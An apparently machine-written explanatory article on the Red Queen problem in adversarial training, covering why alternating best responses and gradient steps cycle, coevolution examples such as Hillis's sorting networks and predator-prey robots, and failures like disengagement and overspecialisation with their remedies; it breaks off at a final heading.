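# Cycling between a policy and its adversary: the Red Queen problem in adversarial training, and its remedies

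## The training loop and the problem it is meant to solve

Adversarial training, in the broad sense, is a family of machine-learning methods that search for situations in which a system fails, train the system on them, and then repeat the search on the improved system. Researchers have used these loops to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models, largely because nobody has to think of every hard situation in advance. The loops can suffer from the Red Queen problem, in which the system and the adversary searching for its failures each keep beating the latest version of the other, but the system's worst-case performance does not improve.

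### A controller and a search for its failures

Suppose an engineer wants a small drone to hover at a fixed point in gusty wind. A control program reads the drone's position and speed many times a second and sets the rotors accordingly. The program's behaviour depends on several thousand adjustable numbers. The drone must never drift more than one metre from its point in any gust up to a stated strength. The engineer can't test every possible gust because gusts vary in direction, force, duration and start time.

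So the engineer works in rounds. She first trains the program in a simulator on ordinary local weather, where the wind comes mostly from the south. Then she freezes it and runs an optimiser that varies the gust and keeps whichever variation pushes the drone furthest out of place. The optimiser finds a short gust from the north that pushes the drone 1.6 metres. She trains the program on that gust until the drone holds its place, freezes it again, and restarts the optimiser. She stops when the optimiser finds no gust that pushes the drone out of place, or when her budget runs out.

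The *policy* is the system being trained to behave well, in this case the control program, and θ is one particular setting of it. The *adversary* is the search procedure, or in other applications a trained model, that looks for inputs or opponents on which the policy does badly. Each input or opponent it proposes, such as a single gust, is an *attack*, written a. A *verifier* judges whether the policy's behaviour is acceptable. For a single drone flight, a line of code that compares the largest drift with one metre is enough, but in other settings the verifier is a trained model and makes mistakes. A verifier that judges a policy against all the allowed attacks together is *complete* if it finds a violation whenever one exists. The engineer's optimiser is not complete, so when it returns nothing, she knows only that it found no bad gust in the computing time it had.

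### What the loop aims at, and what each step solves

Let L(θ, a) be the loss, a number that measures how badly policy θ does under attack a. For the drone it is the greatest drift in metres. The *worst-case loss* of a policy is the largest loss that any allowed attack can inflict on it:

W(θ) = max over a of L(θ, a)

The engineer wants the policy for which this number is smallest. Written out in full, her goal is the minimax objective:

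min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a)

The inner part of the expression finds the attack that hurts each possible policy most. The outer part then selects the policy that is hurt least by its most harmful attack. The order matters because the policy is fixed before the adversary chooses an attack.

The loop does something else. In round t it carries out two steps:

aₜ = the attack a that maximises L(θₜ, a)

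θₜ₊₁ = the policy θ that minimises L(θ, aₜ)

Both steps compute a *best response*, the choice that does best against a fixed opponent. The adversary's step matches the inner part of the objective, because L(θₜ, aₜ) equals W(θₜ) if the search is perfect. The policy's step differs from the objective because it contains no maximum over attacks. It finds the policy that does best against only the latest gust.

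A table with three possible settings of the controller and two gusts is enough to show the difference. The entries are drifts in metres.

| Policy | Gust from the north | Gust from the south | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braced against the south | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Braced against the north | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The balanced setting solves the minimax problem and is the only one of the three that keeps the drone within a metre under every gust, but it is never a best response to any gust the optimiser proposes. When the optimiser proposes the north gust, the policy's step selects the setting braced against the north, because its drift of 0.2 metres is the smallest in that column. The engineer sees the drift under that gust fall from 1.6 to 0.2 metres, while the worst-case loss remains at 1.6. Further rounds may not help, because the policy can cycle,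 returning to earlier strategies while each step looks like an improvement against the current opponent.

The settings in the table involve a trade-off, and the loop can work well without one. If a fourth setting drifted only 0.2 metres in both gusts, retraining might well find it. But in a round that counts only the north gust, the policy's step would not favour it over the setting braced against the north, because the two score the same in that gust.

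### Why anyone trains against an opponent that adapts

A fixed set of tests leaves training with little to correct as the policy nears passing all of them, and nothing once it does. A person can write harder tests, but only by guessing where the policy is weak. An adversary that responds to the current policy finds these weaknesses by search, and it has to find harder attacks as the policy improves. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), conditions that match a learner's present skill also help it discover progressively better strategies, so the opponent also provides exercises of increasing difficulty. Nolfi and Pagliuca point out that opponents that keep changing their behaviour automatically generate a large amount of training data.

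Another reason to use an adaptive opponent is that it simplifies scoring. In *Rules of Engagement*, a thesis on competitive coevolution (the simultaneous evolution of candidates whose success depends on beating one another), Cartlidge (2004) asks how anyone would write a formula for tennis ability. An adaptive opponent removes the need for a formula, because it is enough to observe which of the two players wins. But a record of who beat whom does not show whether both players have improved. Cartlidge attributes all the failures he catalogues in such systems, including cycling, to this relative scoring.

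### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis (1990) established the approach in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* with a successful search for short sorting networks, run on a parallel computer with 65,536 processors. A sorting network sorts a fixed number of values through a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison looks at the values in two set positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Networks with fewer comparisons are better. For sixteen inputs, Bose and Nelson needed 65 comparisons in 1962 and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced the number to 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found a network with 60, which was still the best known when Hillis wrote.

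Hillis first used simulated evolution with ordinary tests. His program kept a population of 65,536 networks, each with between 60 and 120 exchanges. It scored them by how many of a random sample of test inputs they sorted correctly, and bred the next generation from the better half. He started every network with the same 32 exchanges because most of the good networks then known began with them. In runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, the same number as the 1962 figure.

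When he inspected the runs, he found a lot of wasted computation. The population would settle on a decent network and stay there because any small change made performance worse at first. Also, after the first few generations, almost every viable network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished one network from another.

Hillis's remedy was to let the tests evolve. A second population, the "parasites", shared a grid with the networks. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs, scored by how many of them the network at the same grid position failed to sort. Here the network is the policy and the parasite is a set of attacks. Selection favors networks that fail less often and parasites that cause more failures. Unlike the drone engineer, Hillis let both sides change at once. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* gives the general form, in which a solution earns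 credit in proportion to the tests it solves and a test in proportion to the solutions that fail it.

With co-evolving tests, the best network had 61 exchanges, four fewer than the best network without them and one more than Green's. Runs with fixed criteria tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no such tendency in the co-evolving runs, even after tens of thousands of generations. Each generation also took less computation, because a few tests were enough once most of them exposed a weakness.

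The improvement from 65 to 61 exchanges is hard to dismiss, because neither the number of exchanges in a network nor its correctness depends on an opponent. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence, so testing a sixteen-input network on all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sequences is a complete check of its correctness, and it takes little compute.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the adaptive opponent. Hillis reports the best network of each kind, but not the number of runs or the spread of results. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but he describes only the evolved version in detail because he found it the most interesting. His figures therefore don't separate the effect of adapting the tests from the effect of merely changing them. Each generation also took less computation, and the longer runs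 this allowed may have contributed to the gain. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) finds the assessments in Hillis's paper "rather intuitive and loose", which seems fair. Hillis also had tens of thousands of networks spread over a grid, with different strains holding different areas. This setup is very different from one policy facing the latest output of one adversary, so his success does not necessarily carry over to the simpler loop.

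### The Red Queen

Hillis described successive waves of epidemic and immunity that kept his population in constant flux, and he considered this a benefit. Others have been less sure, and they named their worry after the Red Queen, a living chess piece in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice runs beside the Queen as fast as she can and finds that she has not moved, because in the Queen's country "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

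The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen took up the image in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. As Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, tells it, Van Valen found that within almost any group of related organisms a species was as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. If N₀ species start together and face a constant extinction rate μ, the number left after time t is

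N(t) = N₀ e^(−μt)

and half of them have gone after a time of ln 2 / μ. The puzzle is why μ should be constant. One would expect adaptation to make a lineage safer, yet Solé cites work on which modern mammal species are just as likely to die out as their ancestors of 200 million years ago. Van Valen's answer was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, and these adapt as well. Prey become faster, predators become faster in response, and in his zero-sum picture nobody gains for good.

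Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, later restated the finding carefully, saying that the extinction rate is constant within observed error and differs from group to group. Biologists have disputed the finding since soon after it appeared. Nautilus (2025) reported a University of Zurich study of 20,000 fossils in which younger species of sharks and rays were more likely to die out than older ones. The outcome of this dispute doesn't affect adversarial training, because computer scientists borrowed only the contrast between continual adaptation and an absolute measure that fails to improve. In the training loop, wins over the current opponent correspond to the adaptation, and W(θ) corresponds to the extinction rate.

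Computer scientists have used the name "Red Queen" both as a warning and to describe a productive arms race. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics* applies it to the shifting conditions that two competing populations create for each other, and counts these as an advantage over evolving one population alone. In its experiment, a predator robot with vision competed against a much faster prey with simpler sensors. Obstacle avoidance, straight navigation and visual tracking emerged relatively quickly, without any effort to design the score.

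The other use of "Red Queen" means motion without progress, as in the subtitle of *Coevolving Cellular Automata*, "Be Aware of the Red Queen!" The EvCA group's *Coevolution in Evolutionary Optimization* likewise contrasts "red queen dynamics", meaning continuous change, with the evolution of behaviour that is good in general. Nolfi and Floreano found experimental support for the warning in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. They scored a predator's controller 1 for catching the prey and 0 otherwise, and scored the prey the opposite way. According to Casas, they concluded that such populations can move between strategies that bring only a temporary advantage, so lasting improvement is not guaranteed. (Casas also applies the name to a separate failure, in which one side has become too strong for either to learn anything.) Simione and Nolfi also treat prolonged progress as only one possible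 outcome of competition, alongside extinction of one side, an optimum for one side that shuts out the other, a local optimum for both, and an endless cycle.

The Red Queen problem arises in adversarial training when θ and a keep changing and each change wins its own contest, but W(θ) does not fall. The scores from those contests cannot show whether this is happening. *Tracking the red queen* (1995) points out that real improvement may look like stasis or even decline when the opponent is also improving. The drone's table shows the opposite error, a large apparent gain with no real one. Hillis could settle the question for any network by testing it on 65,536 inputs. The drone engineer has no such list of tests, so she must judge each new controller by something other than the gust she has just trained it to withstand.

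## Why alternating best responses go round in circles

The drone's table shows how one round of retraining can miss the best setting. A table of losses for three attacks and four policies is enough to follow the loop over many rounds.

| Policy | a1 | a2 | a3 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| P2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

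P1, P2 and P3 are specialists. Each has zero loss under one attack and the maximum loss of 1 under another. R, for "robust", corresponds to the drone's balanced setting. Its loss is at most 0.3 under every attack, and it solves the minimax problem.

### Six winning moves

Suppose training starts from attack a1, and each side in turn switches to its best response.

| Move | New choice | Loss before | Loss after | Worst-case loss of the current policy |
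|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy responds to a1 | P1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Adversary responds to P1 | a2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy responds to a2 | P2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversary responds to P2 | a3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy responds to a3 | P3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adversary responds to P3 | a1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The adversary is now back at a1, the policy responds with P1, and the run repeats for as long as the budget lasts.

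Each improvement is real, since P2 removes the whole loss that a2 caused for P1, and a3 exposes a serious weakness in P2. But the worst-case loss stays at 1 throughout. The loop never selects R because R comes second against every attack, with a loss of 0.3 that is lower than 0.7 and 1 but higher than 0.

The contest is *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Here the cycle has six steps: P1 beats a1, which beats P3, which beats a3, which beats P2, which beats a2, which beats P1. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) reviews work in which intransitivity helps by keeping a population diverse and stopping it from settling too early on one strategy. The paper also describes how intransitivity distorts scoring, since a strong strategy can look weak if it is tested at an unfavourable point in the cycle.

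### Why the run cannot settle

The table gives different values depending on who has to commit first. If the policy commits first and the adversary then picks the worst attack, the best the policy can do is R:

min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a) = 0.3

If the adversary commits first, the policy always has a specialist ready, and the loss is nothing:

max over a of min over θ of L(θ, a) = 0

The second value, the maximin, can never exceed the first, because moving second is never a disadvantage. When the two differ, no pair of choices is stable. Suppose θ* and a* were best responses to each other. Then L(θ*, a*) would be the worst-case loss of θ*, because a* is the worst attack on it, so the loss would be at least 0.3. But θ* would also be the best policy against a*, so the same loss would be at most 0, which is a contradiction. The alternating run therefore never settles on one pair, and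 since the table has only twelve pairs, it must eventually return to one it has already visited.

The gap closes if each side may choose a *mixture*, a probability distribution over its options. If the adversary picks each attack a third of the time, each specialist has an average loss of about 0.567 and R has 0.3, so the policy cannot get its average loss below 0.3. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two values are always equal in finite games of this kind when both sides may mix. But the alternating loop gives the policy only one attack at a time.

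### The same ring in robots

Nolfi and Floreano, in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, sketched a ring with four links and then found it in their predator and prey robots. They evolved 100 simulated robots of each kind for 100 generations, with a prey that could move twice as fast as the predator. In all ten runs the predators moved between two broad strategies, and so did the prey:

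| | Prey keeps still or hides by a wall (B1) | Prey moves fast and avoids walls (B2) |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases (A1) | Predator tends to win | Prey tends to win |
| Predator waits and strikes when the prey comes near (A2) | Prey tends to win | Predator tends to win |

A predator that chases catches prey that sits still, so the prey does better to run, because it is faster. The predator then does better to wait for the prey to come close. Once the predator waits, the prey is safest sitting still again, and the predator soon goes back to chasing.

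In the best run, the prey took up fast movement at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generation 58 and again at generation 98. The predators took up waiting at generation 10, dropped it after 28 generations, and rediscovered it at generation 57. Nolfi and Floreano scored each robot against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, which gave selection some memory, but these absences lasted about twenty generations. When they tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all generations, average performance over the ten runs did not improve over time.

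The prey evolved a counterpart of R. It circled slowly while it waited and ran as soon as its sensors picked up the predator, which in principle works against both chasing and waiting. Evolution later turned it back into one of the pure strategies. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that the hybrid was less effective against either predator than the specialised response to that predator, which is why the loop skips R. The hybrid doesn't match R exactly, because it also had a plain weakness. The prey had no sensors on its left and right rear and sometimes noticed the predator too late. The strategies in the table are also classes of similar behaviours that win with some probability, and a population usually contained several at once, so the robots' cycle was much less regular than the six moves above.

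### Small steps circle too

Engineers seldom train a neural network all the way to a best response. More often both sides take small steps along a gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. One might hope that small steps would avoid jumping from one specialist to the next and let the two sides settle on a compromise. The simplest test is a loss with one number for each side:

f(x, y) = xy

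The policy controls x and tries to make f small, and the adversary controls y and tries to make it large. The solution is x = 0, y = 0, because with x at zero the adversary can do no damage. If both sides take a step of size η at the same moment, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ

Squaring and adding these, the cross terms cancel, and the squared distance from the solution obeys

xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²)

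So every step takes the pair further from the solution. With η = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the distance by about 1.64, while the pair makes a little over one and a half turns around the solution. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, it takes a thousand steps to cover the same angle, and the distance still grows by 5 per cent. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. The joint gradient always points along the tangent to a circle around the solution, so a straight step in that direction ends outside the circle.

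Taking turns changes the result. If the adversary waits for the policy's new x before it moves, then yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ₊₁, and a little algebra shows that the quantity

xₜ² + yₜ² − ηxₜyₜ

never changes. For η below 2 this describes an ellipse around the solution. The pair stays on it, neither escaping nor getting closer, and with η = 0.1 its distance from the solution varies by only about 5 per cent. If the adversary may use any y between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss of a given x is |x|, and along the ellipse this number keeps rising and falling. Bailey and colleagues proved the general version, in which x and y are lists of numbers and a matrix A couples them. Provided that the step sizes satisfy √(η₁η₂) ≤ 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ measures the strength of the coupling, almost every starting point sees the pair return arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

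The circling depends on the update rule as well as the game. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, 2018) studied momentum, the common practice of adding a fraction of the last step to the current one. Of the combinations of step order and momentum they compared on games of this form, only alternating steps with negative momentum converged, because subtracting part of the last step acts like friction. Other corrected methods also direct each step inside the circle, and some have been proven to converge.

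It is less clear whether these corrections work in larger games. Shi and colleagues ran one of them, optimistic gradient descent, on rock-paper-scissors and used KL divergence, a standard measure, to track how far the final mixture was from the equilibrium. The divergence fell to about 0.000005 with three strategies, but barely changed from its starting value in versions with 100 and 1,000. An uncorrected evolutionary method ended slightly further from the equilibrium than it started, even with three strategies.

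### What the recurrence theorem covers

Learners that remember past rounds can also cycle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, analysed a large family of these learners, called "follow the regularized leader". Each learner keeps a running total of how well each of its options would have done so far. It plays the mixture of options that maximises its expected total minus a penalty, which stops it from putting all its probability on the option with the highest total. Different penalties give different well-known algorithms.

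Their theorem concerns two players with exactly opposed payoffs who adjust continuously and know exactly what each option would have earned. It assumes that the game has an interior equilibrium, a pair of mixtures that are best responses to each other and give every option positive probability. Under these conditions, almost every trajectory is *recurrent*, returning arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

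The proof combines two facts. First, because a player's payoffs for its own options depend only on what the opponent does, a cloud of starting points, suitably measured, keeps its volume as it moves. Second, a quantity comparable to the energy of a pendulum stays constant along each trajectory, which keeps it from running off to infinity. Poincaré showed in 1890 that a flow that preserves volume and has bounded paths must keep coming back.

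The theorem applies to the table without R. The equilibrium then gives each specialist and each attack a probability of one third, and the policy's expected loss is 0.567. The players' strategies circle around this point without settling on it. Their average over time does converge to equilibrium, which is why averaging is a possible remedy. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) uses recurrence to show more generally that no continuous measure of the state of play can keep rising or keep falling. The worst-case loss of a mixture is one such measure, so it can't keep falling.

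Adding R to the table removes the interior equilibrium, because every equilibrium then puts the policy entirely on R. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that play in such games approaches the set of options that some equilibrium uses, so here the policy converges to R. This happens because, over one round of a1, a2 and a3, each specialist accumulates a loss of 1.7 and R only 0.9. Alternating best responses therefore fail on the full table, but a learner that keeps track of its cumulative losses does not. The failure comes from combining an intransitive game with a rule that responds only to the latest opponent.

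Real training is noisy and proceeds in discrete steps, and noise doesn't remove the problem. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) adds random error to the payoffs that the same family of learners sees. In games with an interior equilibrium, the learners then stop returning to where they started, but on average they drift away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. Recurrence also isn't limited to two players with opposed payoffs. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) splits any finite game into a part where the players' interests align and a part where they conflict, and proves recurrence for one standard learning rule in games made only of the conflicting part.

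### Skill and cycles in the same game

Few contests are as circular as rock-paper-scissors. A strong chess player beats a beginner whatever their styles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made the distinction exact for games in which both players draw from the same set of agents and one's gain is the other's loss. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which agent v beats agent w. The game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating f and the margin is the difference in ratings:

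φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

A game is *cyclic* if every agent's margins average to zero over all opponents, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

Suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. An agent's rating is its average margin over all three agents, counting a tie with itself, so A has a rating of 1, B of 0 and C of −1. From the ratings alone, we would expect A to beat B by 1, B to beat C by 1 and A to beat C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual margins leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3. In *self-play*, each new agent only has to beat the latest one. Starting from C, training finds B and then A, and the rating rises each time. Only C beats A, so training then returns to C, which wins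 by 1 point but has the lowest rating of the three.

Self-play is safe when beating the latest agent implies beating all the earlier ones. This holds in any transitive game. It also holds if the chance of winning rises with the difference in ratings, as the Elo system used in chess assumes.

A policy and its adversary come from different sets, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. One can make the contest symmetric by giving each contestant both a policy and an attack, and scoring the damage its attack does minus the damage its policy suffers. Without R in the table, each specialist's average loss over the attacks and each attack's average damage over the specialists are both 0.567, so every contestant has the same rating and the game is purely cyclic. Adding R introduces a transitive part, since R has an average loss of only 0.3. Alternation doesn't take this difference into account because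 a best response uses only one column of the table, while the rating depends on all three.

### Spinning tops

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that in games people enjoy playing, the amount of cycling depends on the level of skill. The paper pictures a game's strategies as an upright spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow at its upper end, where a few excellent strategies beat nearly everything, and at its lower end, where strategies lose to nearly everything. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another.

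They proved that the middle can be enormous. If two players can exchange n bits of information through their moves while each can still win or lose, then for any pattern of wins and losses, some set of about 2ⁿ strategies produces it. Each strategy uses its early moves to signal an identity number, looks up which player should win under the pattern, and plays accordingly. By this argument, Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the theorem shows that vast cycles exist, but not that training will encounter them.

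For most of the nine real games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose, and computed which agents beat which. All the real games showed the spinning-top shape. They then simulated a simple learner that started with a small group of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled in every real game. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the learner almost always reached the strongest agents. In an artificial game that was purely transitive, a group of one was enough, and in a purely cyclic game no group size prevented cycling.

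Human play offers some independent support. *JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 records of human Xiangqi (Chinese chess) games and found that intransitivity was greatest among strategies of medium strength.

This shape may not apply to adversarial training in general. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people like games that reward practice and allow different styles, and that these two features produce the shape. The contests between a controller and a gust of wind, or between a language model and someone trying to misuse it, are not chosen for being enjoyable, so they may lack these features. Even Blotto, a game of dividing troops among battlefields that game theorists often study, doesn't fit the shape. Its cycles keep getting wider as skill increases, so a stronger player has more styles to worry about.

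### When alternation makes progress

Alternation works best when the loss separates into a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the attack:

L(θ, a) = g(θ) + h(a)

The best response to any attack is then the policy with the smallest g, and a single full step finds it. Even without separation, the loop avoids cycling if one policy is the unique best response to every attack, which can happen when no trade-off forces the policy to specialise.

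Even when a stable pair of choices exists, alternating best responses may not reach it. Suppose we add to the table a fourth attack, a4, that inflicts a loss of 0.5 on each specialist and 0.35 on R. R and a4 are now best responses to each other, the minimax and maximin values are both 0.35, and a run that starts from a4 goes to R and stays there. But a run that starts from a1 cycles exactly as before, because one of the old attacks always inflicts a larger loss on the current specialist than a4 does. The adversary therefore never chooses a4, the only attack that would lead the policy to R.

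With gradient steps, progress depends on how much of the loss each side can improve without regard to the other. Take

f(x, y) = xy + (c/2)(x² − y²)

The extra term pulls x towards zero when the policy minimises and y towards zero when the adversary maximises. A simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηc)² + η². With η = 0.1 and c = 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so a hundred steps shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value. Without the extra term, the same steps multiplied it by 1.64. The order of moves can also decide whether the steps converge in games with such terms. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) includes experiments in which alternating steps converged while simultaneous steps of the same size, with the same momentum, diverged.

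## Other ways the loop stalls, and how to tell them apart

The worst-case loss can stop falling for reasons other than cycling. One side may be so far ahead that neither learns anything. Both may be competing over a single skill while their other skills decay, or they may have settled into a draw. These failures are easy to mistake for cycling because the contest scores can look similar, but they need different remedies. Training against old opponents again helps a policy that has forgotten how to beat them, but it does nothing for a policy that loses to every opponent it meets.

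The failures are easiest to see in games where the experimenter can tell which player is better. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) defines three such "numbers games". Each player is a number or a short list of numbers, and higher is better. The experimenter can read these numbers, but the players learn only who won.

In the simplest game, the larger number wins. In the intransitive game, each player is a pair of numbers, and only the position where the two pairs are closest counts. So (1, 6) beats (4, 5), because their second numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5. Likewise, (4, 5) beats (2, 4). But (2, 4) beats (1, 6), because their first numbers are closer and 2 is more than 1. Watson and Pollack also showed that a contest can oscillate and fail without intransitivity, for example because skill has several dimensions.

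### One side too far ahead

*Disengagement* occurs when one side becomes so dominant that the other gets no usable training signal. Suppose the policies in the simplest game are at 20, 22 and 25 and the attacks are at 60, 62 and 65. The policy at 25 is better than the one at 20, but both lose every contest, so selection doesn't favor it. The best policy would have to climb 36 steps before it won a contest. Until then, its changes are random and may make it worse. The attacks have the same problem, since they all have perfect scores.

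Cartlidge explains how competition itself leads to this state. Suppose most attacks beat every policy, and a few still lose to the better policies. Only those few distinguish good policies from bad, but they have the lowest scores, so selection removes them. The risk is greater when one side has the easier task, as evaders usually do early in a pursuit game. Shi and colleagues, who call the failure "detachment", add that it can begin when the two sides change at different speeds.

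The loop can also stall when each player meets too few opponents. In the simplest numbers game, two populations of 25 both reach the maximum when each player meets 15 opponents, but they periodically disengage when each meets only one.

Disengagement can even follow success. Once a sorting network sorts every input correctly, all of Hillis's tests fail equally against it, so they drift. Cartlidge points out that drifting tests probably become easier, which weakens the pressure that kept the networks correct.

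One way to tell disengagement from cycling is to check whether the same side keeps winning. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) studies a contest over a secret key that two parties share through quantum signals. The defender chooses the error rate at which to abandon the key, and new attackers adapt to that choice. The contest did not settle, and the paper argues that a weak defender was not the reason, because a weak defender would lose consistently and the contest would settle in the attacker's favour. It also argues that a more capable defender would not settle either, but it tested only a defender with this one threshold to adjust.

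### Rewarding attacks that sometimes fail

Cartlidge and his supervisor, Seth Bullock, developed a remedy called *reduced virulence*. The name comes from parasites, which can die out themselves if they kill all their hosts. The method stops giving the highest reward to the attack that wins most often. Let x be the number of contests an attack wins, divided by the most that any current attack wins. Its fitness is then

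f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v is the virulence, a setting between 0.5 and 1. The same formula can be written as 1 − (1 − x/v)², so fitness reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals v and falls on either side. Suppose three attacks each face 20 policies.

| Wins out of 20 | x | Fitness at v = 1 | Fitness at v = 0.75 | Fitness at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
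| 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |

The attacks keep their ordinary ranking when v is 1, but when v is 0.75 the attack that wins 15 of its 20 contests leaves the most offspring. The policies can also learn from this attack, because five of them beat it and fifteen do not, whereas every policy gets the same score against the attack that wins all 20.

Rosin's earlier remedy, the "phantom parasite", removes only the extra reward for a perfect score. An attack that wins 19 of 20 contests does as well as one that wins all 20, so attacks still gain by winning nearly everything. Cartlidge tested reduced virulence on a numbers game, a coin-tossing game and sorting networks. He reports that it countered disengagement in simple and complex problems and outperformed the only known competitors. Combined with techniques that keep a population diverse, it also reduced overspecialisation and mediocre stability.

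If every attack already wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and the formula gives them all the same fitness, so the method has to take effect before then. The method also deliberately discards the strongest attacks. The resulting adversary may train the policy well, but its success rate will understate the policy's worst-case loss, so an engineer should store the strongest attacks for testing.

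### Skill in one place only

A policy *overspecialises* when it concentrates on one feature of its current opponents and neglects the rest. This can happen in compare-on-one, a variant of the numbers games that is one of the test problems in Bader-Natal and Pollack's *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*. The policy and the attack are each a pair of numbers, and the game compares them only in the position of the attack's larger number. The policy survives if its number in that position is at least as large as the attack's.

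Against the attack (50, 10), only the first number counts. The policies (55, 40) and (55, 5) both survive, so nothing keeps the second number from falling. If the adversary keeps raising its first number, the policy may go from (30, 30) to (70, 5) while winning more and more contests. The old policy could withstand any attack with no number above 30, but the new one loses to (0, 6). Cartlidge compares this to tennis players who face slow opponents and learn only to hit harder, while their accuracy and stamina decline.

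Unlike a cycling policy, an overspecialised one can keep changing in the same direction, and its weakness shows only against an opponent with a different strength.

One remedy, resource sharing, makes each attack worth one point, split among the policies that beat it. If ten policies beat (50, 10), each gets a tenth of a point. A policy that alone beats (0, 20) gets a whole point, so the scoring rewards the neglected skill. This works only if some adversary still plays (0, 20).

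### A draw that neither side can improve

In a *mediocre stable state*, which Ficici and Pollack described in 1998, both sides stop improving well short of the best they could do. The intransitive numbers game has a simple example. Suppose the policy and the attack are both (20, 20), equal numbers count as a draw, and each side changes one number at a time, keeping the change only if its score improves. If the policy moves to (21, 20), the game compares the second numbers because they are closest, and they are still equal, so the result is still a draw. Raising either number to 100 also gives a draw. A side can win only by changing both numbers at once, for example to (21, 21), and neither does because each changes only one at a time.

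A learner that also accepts equally good changes would drift out of this state. A mediocre state is harder to leave when selection punishes any departure from it. Cartlidge describes two populations of chess players who alternate colours and deliberately lose every game they play as black. Each side wins half its games and has no need to play well. He also describes a game between coin tossers and predictors. If half the predictors always call heads and the rest always call tails, each is right half the time against a fair coin, as is a predictor who guesses at random. But a tosser who always produces tails beats the heads-callers every time, while the random guesser still wins half.

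According to Cartlidge, nobody had developed a technique specifically against mediocre stability by 2004. An even score between two mediocre opponents is also easy to mistake for success, because two well-matched experts would produce the same score.

### Why the win rate cannot show progress

In the simplest numbers game, evenly matched players each win half their contests whether both are at 10 or both are at 90, because the win rate depends only on the gap between them. Cartlidge cites school-leaving exams in England and Wales, where pass rates had risen for 21 years in a row. Pass rates alone can't be used to tell whether students had improved or the exams had become easier.

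A policy's win rate can even rise as the policy gets worse. In the intransitive game, the policy (20, 40) loses to the attack (25, 33) because the first numbers are closer together and the policy's is smaller. If the policy lowers its second number to 37, the second numbers become the closer pair, and the policy wins because 37 is greater than 33.

A success rate measured on small samples can rise and fall as if the attacker and defender were taking turns in the lead, even when neither is adapting. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), an experiment on code security, the attacker's rate of escaping detection went from 0.50 to 0.25, 0.75, 0.67, 0.50 and finally 0. Each figure came from only two to four rounds, and according to the paper, an attacker with a fixed success rate of 0.45 could produce the whole range. The final 0 came from three failures in three rounds, which such an attacker would produce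 17 per cent of the time.

### Tests against earlier opponents

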